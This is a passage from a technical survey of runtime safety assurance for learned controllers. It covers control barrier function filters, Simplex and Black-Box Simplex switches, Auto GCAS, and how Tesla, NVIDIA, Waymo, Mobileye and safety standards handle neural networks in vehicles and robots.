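### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex switch replaces the whole command, even if a small change would have been enough. A safety filter makes the small change. The designer defines a function h of the state, called a control barrier function, that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. In every cycle, the filter picks the command u closest to the network's command that satisfies

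dh/dt ≥ −αh

and stays within the actuators' limits. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so the command must not let it fall any further. Deeper inside, h may fall, but only at a rate proportional to what is left. It can therefore shrink towards zero but never cross it. The constant α sets how quickly the machine may approach the edge.

For the car, h can be the margin from the earlier proof, d − v²/(2b). If u is the acceleration, h changes at the rate −v(1 + u/b), and the condition becomes

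u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

If v = 10 m/s, d = 11 m, b = 5 m/s² and α = 5 per second, then h is 1 m and the limit is 5 × (0.5 − 1) = −2.5 m/s². If the network outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s², the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead. A tenth of a second later, the speed is 9.75 m/s, the gap is 10.01 m and h is about 0.51 m. If the network still outputs a positive acceleration, the filter brakes at 3.7 m/s². Braking builds up gradually, whereas a switch to the backup would have applied the full 5 m/s² immediately.

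A smaller α makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s, the filter starts slowing it at a gap of 20 metres when α is 1, and at 12 metres when α is 5.

A large α can be dangerous on a real computer, because the inequality is only guaranteed at the moment of calculation, while the command stays in force for the whole period. With α = 20, the filter would let the car continue at 10 m/s with a gap of 10.5 metres. One period later the gap would be 9.5 metres, less than the 10 metres the car needs to stop.

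With h defined this way, the limit never requires more than full braking while h is at least zero, so a permitted command always exists. This is true only because the formula for h includes the braking limit. If the designer assumed the car could brake at 8 m/s² but it can only manage 5 m/s², the guarantee fails. With α = 5, the filter lets the car hold 10 m/s until the gap is 8.25 metres, although the car needs 10 metres to stop. Soon afterwards the condition requires more braking than the car has, and the optimisation has no solution.

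Conflicting constraints can have the same effect. A vehicle might need to brake at 3 m/s² or more to avoid hitting a lorry ahead, but at no more than 2 m/s² to avoid being hit by a car close behind. The software still has to send some command, usually the one that breaks the constraints least, but the guarantee no longer applies. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require a proof that a permitted command exists in every safe state. Learned filters often lack such a proof, including the one that left more than half of Nath and colleagues' runs unsafe.

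### Retraining the network while the backup drives

Phan and colleagues added retraining to the Simplex cycle. While the backup is in control, the network keeps computing commands, but the machine does not execute them. A simulator predicts what each command would have done, and reinforcement learning penalises those that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region. The network can change during operation because the safety proof does not depend on it.

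One test used a simulated rover with 32 distance sensors pointing in all directions. The rover seeks a target among 12 obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s. The backup controller brakes to a standstill, turns to a random safe heading and drives on until there is enough room. At top speed, it takes over before the nearest reading falls below 0.41 metres, which is the braking distance plus clearance. It hands control back at 0.81 metres, a higher threshold that prevents rapid switching between controllers.

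The other test was an artificial pancreas, a pump that gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin lowers blood sugar dangerously, and the pump can't take insulin back out. The backup can only switch the pump off, so it must act before an overdose. Phan and colleagues stopped the network's training early so that the backup would need to intervene.

The table shows how the networks performed without a backup, before and after retraining, in 1,000 runs each.

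| Result | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Rover: proposes an unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |
| Rover: reaches the target | 865 | 970 |
| Pancreas: reaches an unrecoverable state | 1,000 | 0 |

The rover needed about 71,000 updates for this. Continuing its original training for another three million steps helped less than these updates did, presumably because they concentrated on situations the rover met. However, the obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, and eight failures in 1,000 runs are still too many to remove the backup. The pancreas result is less impressive than it looks because the network started so poor.

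Another experiment, on a pendulum, shows that a network can become dependent on its backup. When the researchers replaced each unsafe command in the training data with the backup's command, the network never learned that its own command was bad. Tested alone, it gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. When they kept the unsafe commands in the data and added a penalty, the network gave no unrecoverable commands in 1,000 runs of 500 steps.

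### A backup that nobody has verified

Full braking is easy to verify, but a backup that steers several aircraft around each other isn't. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the proof of the backup with checks during operation:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup, which can itself be a neural network, extends this command into a complete sequence that should end in a situation that stays safe for ever.
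3. The switch simulates the whole sequence and checks it.
4. If the sequence is safe, the switch stores it and executes the first command. Otherwise it discards the sequence and executes the next command of the one it stored earlier.

The machine always keeps a command sequence that has been checked for safety, much as an MPC controller keeps its previous plan. If checking a new sequence takes too long, the machine follows the stored one. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe even if both controllers are wrong, provided that it starts with a safe sequence and the switch never accepts an unsafe one.

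They demonstrated this with simulated F-16 fighters that started on a circle and flew towards its centre. The main controller flew each aircraft straight across the circle. The backup was the ACAS Xu networks, which were designed for encounters between two aircraft and can themselves steer aircraft into a collision. The first stored sequence made every aircraft fly in circles. The switch had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

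| Aircraft | Smallest distance, ACAS Xu networks alone | Smallest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone pushed the aircraft much further off course than necessary. With 15 aircraft, the fighters flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

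A margin of half a foot is acceptable only because the switch predicted the flights with the same model the simulation used. A real aircraft would need a larger margin, and the switch would have to calculate every position the aircraft might reach. Mehmood and colleagues did this calculation for seven simple robots in about two milliseconds, but the robots' equations were linear, unlike those of an F-16.

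Computing time is another obstacle. A laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. At that rate, simulating a minute of flight for 15 aircraft, one after another, takes about 16 seconds, but a new decision is due every two seconds. If the checks never finish in time, the aircraft stay safe by following the stored sequence, and the main controller never flies them.

### How much of the network's performance survives

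The safety of a Simplex system and much of its performance depend on the backup. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues measured both in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), using a simulated delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its planned path on a pavement. The main controller was an RL network. The backup drove at no more than 0.5 m/s and used pure pursuit, a simple law that steers towards a point on the path one metre ahead.

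To find the recoverable region, they simulated the backup about 1.2 million times with different starting positions and random paths. In the region they chose, the backup stayed within 0.681 metres of the path and took at most 12.45 seconds to settle, so they used 12.45 seconds as the dwell time.

The table shows the results of 30 runs for each controller on a track with sharp corners. Jäger and colleagues also tested a second network, whose training they had stopped early to make it unsafe.

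| Controller | Largest distance from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Trained network with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Under-trained network | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Under-trained network with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Backup alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Regulated pure pursuit | 0.734 m | 0.949 m/s |

Simplex kept both networks within the one-metre limit. But the trained network with Simplex was hardly faster than the backup alone and strayed further from the path, so the network contributed almost nothing on this track. Regulated pure pursuit, a more adaptable, network-free version of the backup's control law, was nearly twice as fast and also stayed within the limit.

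The dwell time explains much of the lost speed. At 0.5 m/s, the robot covers about 6 metres during the 12.45-second dwell time, and the track's straight sections are 7.5 to 10 metres long. One takeover at a corner therefore lasts for most of the next straight. On a gently curved track, the trained network with Simplex drove at practically the same speed as the network alone and followed the path slightly more accurately than the backup.

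The under-trained network's 0.936 metres is also well above the 0.681 metres found in the backup's simulations. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to sharp corners that their random paths had not covered. Because the recoverable region was found by testing, even 1.2 million simulations don't prove that the switch is safe.

### Auto GCAS

The US Air Force uses the same idea with a human as the unverified controller. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), installed on F-16s from autumn 2014, continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow in one fixed recovery manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. If that path comes too close to the terrain in a stored map, the system takes over and carries out the manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the way is clear.

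Hobbs, who works for the US Air Force, and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

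Hobbs and colleagues put the system's reliability at 98 per cent. That rate greatly improves an unconscious pilot's chances, but it would be far too low for a controller that flies all the time.

The system's designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. In 1995, researchers tested what pilots would consider unnecessary by having them dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The tests led to the rule that the system should act only in the last 1.5 seconds before a pull-up would be too late. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 metres in that time.

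The other two priorities also limit the protection. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a component it relies on has failed. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying, or switch the system off. A robot's owner may likewise reduce the safety margins or switch off the backup if it takes over from the network unnecessarily.

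### Plants that cannot stop

A car can brake to a stop and stay there indefinitely, though on a motorway this is safe only if the cars behind also stop. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so it usually circles in clear air instead, which gives a person time to help before the fuel runs out. Switching off an insulin pump is also safe only for a limited time, because it prevents low blood sugar but lets blood sugar rise.

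A walking robot has even less time. If its joints lock or lose power mid-step, it falls, and a heavy humanoid can injure someone by falling. Its backup controller has to keep it walking until it is standing securely.

A simple model, closely related to the stick balanced on a palm, shows how demanding this is. Treat the robot as a weight at height z that passes over its standing foot at speed v. To come to rest, the robot has to put its other foot down at a distance of

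(v/p)·e^(pt), with p = √(g/z)

in front of the first, where t is the time until the foot lands. At 1 m/s, with the weight 0.9 metres up, a foot that lands after 0.3 seconds has to be 82 centimetres ahead. If it lands a tenth of a second later, the distance is 1.13 metres, which is further than most humanoids could step.

The switch would have to check that the robot can reach this spot in time and that the spot is free, level and not slippery. The model leaves out the ankles and arms, which can help a little. Researchers have applied safety filters to two-legged robots and exoskeletons, according to Hobbs and colleagues. A guarantee for a whole humanoid would still need an invariant set that holds through every contact, so for this kind of robot the backup is about as hard to verify as a complete non-learned controller.

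Some machines need several backups, and these can conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, avoiding one danger may make the other worse. One experimental design handles the most critical danger first, even if that means crossing the airspace boundary. A combined system can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

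### A switch with the wrong picture

The switch can check a command only against the state it receives. If the network and the switch use the same perception software and it misses a pedestrian, the network commands the car to drive on and the switch allows it. Perception Simplex avoids this by giving the safety channel its own lidar detector.

Wrong measurements can also turn the backup into a hazard. If they showed an upright F-16 as upside down, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft over and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its supporting systems and blocks the manoeuvre if one of them fails. The aircraft then loses the backup's protection, but the pilot is still flying it. A robot without a pilot would need another way to respond to such a failure.

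An independent safety channel can also react much faster than a large network. The machine's safe speed then depends on the channel's latency rather than the network's.

### Proposals for foundation models

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing the Simplex architecture around foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and include VLAs. This would limit a model's authority over the machine, even if the model is highly capable. A filter would correct individual commands that break a limit, and a verified controller would take over if the assumptions behind the safety argument no longer held. The controller might brake, hover or continue at reduced speed, depending on the machine.

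This design differs from earlier ones mainly in the information the switch receives. Zheng and colleagues want the foundation model to help build an explicit description of the scene that lists objects, positions and relations, each with its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is valid. The limits could then tighten as uncertainty grows, before anything goes wrong. Developers would set some of the thresholds by testing, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds found this way are not guarantees.

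Zheng and colleagues also identify the weak point of their proposal. If the scene description omits a pedestrian, all later reasoning can be formally correct and still be wrong about the street. The paper proposes a research programme and reports no experiments, so it provides no evidence that the approach works for a VLA.

A filter on a household robot could enforce limits on speed, force and distance from people, because sensors can measure all three. This would prevent some serious injuries. But it wouldn't stop the robot from putting a metal bowl in a microwave and switching it on, because the robot can do that without breaking any of those limits.

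## What manufacturers use and what certification requires

Manufacturers sell cars and robots in which neural networks make most of the driving or walking decisions. Some keep a conventional controller or a separate checker alongside the network, but almost everything known about these designs comes from the companies themselves. Regulators and crash testers have checked how some of the vehicles behave, but they have not published a formal proof about any of them.

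### Tesla's switch to a single network

In early 2024, Tesla began giving customers version 12 of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. According to the release notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, one end-to-end network for city streets replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++. Tesla kept the hand-written commands for motorways until the end of September 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

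Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, as saying that the old modular code was easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, if a deep puddle blocks the lane and the oncoming lane is empty, a programmer would have to specify how much discomfort justifies crossing the line, and for how long, while a network can learn this from recordings of human drivers. Tesla's network makes the driving decisions, but anti-lock braking and stability control still act between its commands and the wheels, as in other cars.

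Tesla has published no safety proof for the network, so outside evidence has to come from tests. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW provisionally approved the supervised version of FSD on 10 April 2026, according to Traficom (2026), the Finnish authority now assessing the system for its own roads. RDW approved FSD as driver assistance, so the driver must stay in control. RDW's *explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* describes more than 18 months of tests on a track and public roads. EVwire reports that RDW itself did over 3,000 hours of testing and over 1,000 test runs, and also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe.

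That is a serious test of ordinary behaviour, but it is too short to show whether FSD prevents or causes deaths. In western Europe, fewer than ten people die per billion kilometres driven, so ordinary drivers covering 1.8 million kilometres would be expected to have at most about 0.02 deaths.

Researchers called the safety figures that Tesla showed to Swedish and Dutch regulators misleading, according to a Reuters review reported in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026). In *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, a response to questions in the Dutch parliament, RDW points out that it also collected and assessed its own data. In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, still asks whether RDW tested the system in other countries and how it monitors the cars on the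 road.

Outsiders can see even less in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. The safety regulator NHTSA has been investigating how Tesla's FSD performs in sun glare, fog and dust, and has upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page are fully redacted or contain Tesla's requests for redaction.

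On 3 September 2026, Tesla put its first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into the data behind Tesla's certification. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency asks, among other things, how much Tesla relied on its judgment that some federal standards don't apply to such a car.

### NVIDIA's two stacks

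NVIDIA runs two complete sets of driving software, or stacks, in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. One is an end-to-end network and the other is conventional. In a January 2026 speech, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the network drives when a "policy and safety evaluator" is confident that it can do so safely, and that the conventional stack drives otherwise. He said NVIDIA spent six or seven years building the conventional stack because nobody can know that a trained network is perfectly safe "until you drive it forever".

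According to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), Sarah Tariq, an NVIDIA vice president, said the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the network's. This sounds like a comparison of two plans, whereas Huang described a judgement about the situation, though the car may do both.

Neither account describes the Simplex switch, which checks only whether the backup could still keep the car safe after the next command. Huang did not explain how the evaluator measures confidence. If the evaluator relies on the network's own confidence, it will fail when that confidence is high but the network's output is wrong.

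Driving software described as "conventional" can still include learned components. In its safety report, NVIDIA describes the older, modular kind as using several neural networks for perception. The CLA's second stack probably does too, even if its planner is explicit code, in which case both stacks could fail to detect the same pedestrian.

NVIDIA calls the second stack "safety-certified", and Huang said that every line of code in the car had a safety certificate. The certificate named in NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* comes from the German testing company TÜV SÜD and covers development processes. A process certificate shows that engineers followed an accepted procedure, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will avoid collisions. The lab that inspects products from NVIDIA's partners has outside accreditation but belongs to NVIDIA.

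NVIDIA reports that the independent organization Euro NCAP tested the CLA and gave it a top award. Euro NCAP tests crash protection and active safety in set scenarios, so its results provide little evidence about which stack the evaluator would choose on an unusual street.

The large Alpamayo model probably doesn't run in the car. The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars* (2026) reports that NVIDIA meant it as a teacher model in the cloud, with smaller versions eventually running in the car. That would make sense because the large model is so slow.

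### Waymo's checker is partly learned

Waymo's robotaxis carry no driver who could take over in an emergency, so a checker matters more there. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model with three learned parts:

- A fast encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and other, less readable, quantities.
- A slower vision-language model looks for unusual situations, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear.
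- A decoder predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car.

Waymo first trains a driving model that is too large to run in the car, then trains a smaller model to imitate it. A separate layer in the car checks the trajectories that the smaller model produces. This layer sounds like a verifiable safety filter.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), however, calls the validation layer "AI-based". The layer checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, using reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". Waymo does not explain which parts are explicit code or whether a proof covers any of them. The layer is also not fully independent. In the 2025 description, the decoder supplies signals for the validation, so an error in the driving model could affect the check on it.

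Waymo presents this design as an advantage over its competitors. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks, because even the best models hallucinate. Understanding AI compared the companies and concluded that they differ less than either side admits, since Waymo also trains its driving model end to end. The explicit list of objects still helps, because engineers can check whether the encoder found everything it should have.

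Waymo claims to have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. Outsiders can check part of this claim because American rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but the result depends on which human drivers they use for comparison. Even 200 million miles of driving provide little evidence about deaths, because American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, and human drivers would have been involved in only two or three over that distance.

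### Mobileye's rule for keeping a distance

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, published the rules that its cars should obey. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call them Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Mobileye presents RSS as part of the driving policy in its products. The best-known rule sets the minimum gap to a car in front:

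d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

Here v_r is the rear car's speed and v_f is the front car's. The rear car responds within ρ seconds and accelerates by at most a before it responds. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than b_max.

The table shows each term for two cars at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

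| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_r·ρ | distance the rear car covers before it responds | 10.0 m |
| a·ρ²/2 | extra distance if it is accelerating | 0.25 m |
| (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) | its braking distance from the higher speed | 55.1 m |
| −v_f²/(2·b_max) | distance the front car covers while braking | −25.0 m |
| d_min | | 40.4 m |

If the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must respond within ρ and brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. For a stationary obstacle, v_f is zero and the formula becomes the condition that Mitsch and colleagues proved for the accelerating car, with ρ in place of the control period T.

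*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that Mobileye wrote the RSS rules as equations of motion without formalising them in logic, so nobody could derive their consequences mechanically. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) then formalised RSS in KeYmaera X and proved the absence of longitudinal collisions (those along the lane). Its method also turns the model into Python code while preserving the proof. This work independently checks the mathematics, but not the software in Mobileye's cars.

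The assumptions are more open to criticism than the algebra. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a car following exactly 40.4 metres behind hits it at about 6 m/s. If the front car hits a lorry and stops almost at once, the car behind hits it at about 14 m/s. A designer could choose parameters that cover such a sudden stop, but the gap would grow to 65 metres, and on a busy road other drivers would keep pulling into it.

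Optimistic values shorten the required gap. With b_min also set to 8 m/s², it shrinks to 12.8 metres, which is fine on dry asphalt but dangerous on ice. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that such a model has to consider, but it leaves the values to developers.

A car that obeys RSS should never cause an accident, but another driver can still hit it. RSS would prevent all accidents only if every car followed its rules and measured its surroundings correctly.

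The RSS formula doesn't depend on how the car plans its route through traffic, so RSS could also filter the outputs of a learned planner.

### Legged robots and industrial arms

Other robot makers besides Figure have also replaced or supplemented explicit control with learning. Boston Dynamics used MPC to make its four-legged Spot walk, and in 2024 it described a network trained by RL that adjusts the MPC controller instead of replacing it. In 2025, Agility Robotics described a network with fewer than a million parameters that controls the whole body of its humanoid, Digit. ANYbotics offers customers a walking controller trained by RL for its robot, ANYmal. These accounts all come from the companies, which have commercial reasons to report progress with learning, and none of them has published a proof that its robot will not fall.

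A separate safety controller usually monitors an industrial arm and can stop it, so the arm's safety does not depend on the controller that plans its movements. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots (revised in 2025), covers functions such as emergency stops, limits on force and speed, and keeping a minimum distance from people.

The distance calculation resembles the one in RSS. Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, a common assumption in machine safety, and the arm moves towards the person at 1 m/s. If the safety controller needs 0.1 seconds to react and the arm needs another 0.3 seconds to stop, the person covers 64 centimetres in that time and the arm about 25. The controller must therefore start reacting while they are at least 89 centimetres apart, plus an allowance for sensor errors and for a hand reaching past the sensor's boundary.

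For many of these functions, manufacturers aim for "performance level d", which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and use two channels so that one fault can't disable the stop. Testing companies such as TÜV SÜD certify many of these safety controllers, so outsiders have examined them much more closely than any walking policy.

A factory could use a VLA to control such an arm and keep the same stopping function. This works because an arm bolted to the floor won't fall over when it stops, although it may drop what it is holding. ISO has started work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay upright, such as humanoids.

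### Following one requirement from text to test

Rules for safety-critical software were developed for explicit code. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software since 2011, defines five levels based on how bad a failure would be. ISO 26262, the standard for cars, has four levels in its current edition, from 2018. Under both, developers write requirements, trace each one to code and to a test, and look for code that doesn't trace back to any requirement.

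In the braking rule example, the car accelerates at up to 2 m/s², brakes at 5 m/s² and updates its control decision every 0.1 seconds.

1. **Vehicle requirement.** The car must not touch a stationary obstacle.
2. **Software requirement.** If the gap is less than 0.1v² + 0.14v + 0.014 metres, or the gap reading is invalid, brake at 5 m/s². Otherwise follow the planner.
3. **Code.** `if (gap < 0.1*v*v + 0.14*v + 0.014 || !valid) u = -5.0; else u = planned;`
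4. **Tests.** At 10 m/s the threshold is 11.414 metres. The planner requests an acceleration of 2 m/s² in each test.

| Gap | Reading valid? | Expected command |
|---|---|---|
| 11.42 m | yes | 2 m/s² |
| 11.41 m | yes | −5 m/s² |
| 11.42 m | no | −5 m/s² |

The second test differs from the first only in the gap, and the third differs from the first only in whether the reading is valid. Together, the three tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Engineers call this modified condition/decision coverage. DO-178C requires it at its highest level, and ISO 26262 highly recommends it at its own highest level.

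If a programmer types 0.014*v instead of 0.14*v, the threshold drops to about 10.15 metres and the second test fails. An engineer can then find the wrong number, correct it and see which requirement it affects.

Suppose a network performs the same task from camera images. Its code is a few loops that multiply, add and apply max(0, z). A single image runs every line, and usually both outcomes of the max, so one test reaches 100 per cent coverage but shows almost nothing about whether the network works. The behaviour comes from millions of parameters, and nobody can trace a requirement to any one of them. If a test fails, the engineers retrain the network, which may break something that worked before.

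The numbers in a learned controller are hard to trace because they come from training, not because the controller uses neurons. An engineer could trace each number in the two-neuron network for the balanced stick, because someone derived those numbers from a control law.

Tracing code to requirements would not have exposed the flaw in MCAS, because the flaw was in the requirements. For cars, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. NVIDIA's safety report gives the example of a perception system that must only rarely fail to detect a pedestrian in the car's path. Showing that the system meets this requirement takes evidence of how often it fails, which code coverage can't provide.

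### What the rules say about learned components

Regulators and standards bodies have been writing additional rules for machine learning. None of the documents in the table requires a formal proof, and only ASTM F3269 comes close to requiring a non-learned component.

| Document | Status | Non-learned component | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (aircraft software) | published 2011 | not required | optional |
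| ISO 26262 (cars) | second edition, 2018 | not required | recommended at the two highest levels |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in cars) | published December 2024 | not required | optional |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 (AI in aviation) | proposed November 2025, consultation until February 2026 | not required | optional |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 (machine learning in aviation) | still a draft in November 2025 | not required | optional |
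| ASTM F3269 (run-time assurance for aircraft) | first published 2017, revised 2021 | trusted monitor and recovery function | not required |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | applies from 20 January 2027 | not required | not required |

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use proofs in place of some tests. Airbus had already done this for parts of the A380's software under the previous version of the standard. A developer with a verified control law can therefore get credit for the proof, but regulators can also approve well-tested software without one.

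EASA, the European aviation regulator, set out an alternative for networks in a March 2024 concept paper. Developers would define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and test the finished network on data not used in training. They would also have to show that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one they tested. The paper covers networks that stop learning before they enter service and leaves RL for later. The November 2025 proposal is EASA's first step towards turning this guidance into regulation.

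SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have similarly limited their joint draft to networks that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. Both documents are therefore much better suited to a camera network that finds a runway than to an RL policy that flies the aircraft.

ASTM F3269 applies the approach of Simplex and Auto GCAS to aircraft functions that nobody can fully certify. Developers must assure the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to a level that matches the danger. The standard doesn't ban neural networks from these parts, but established assurance methods work best on explicit code, so in practice they are likely to be non-learned. ASTM standards are voluntary unless a regulator or a manufacturer adopts them.

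For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with requirements for data, training and monitoring after release. Developers have to argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster and with less agreement among its members than a full standard.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics on which ISO 26262 builds, lists the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at the top three of its four safety levels. Developers may still use it at those levels, but they have to justify the choice.

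Under the EU Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must have an independent body assess any component that performs a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". For many conventional safety components, they can assess conformity themselves if they follow the recognised European standards. The regulation also requires that self-evolving machinery stay within its defined task and movement space, and that people can correct it at any time.

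The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is debatable whether the term covers a network that no longer changes after training. The special assessment applies only to networks that perform safety functions. A manufacturer can avoid it by using a network to move a robot arm and a conventional safety controller to stop the arm. Many factories already have such a controller.
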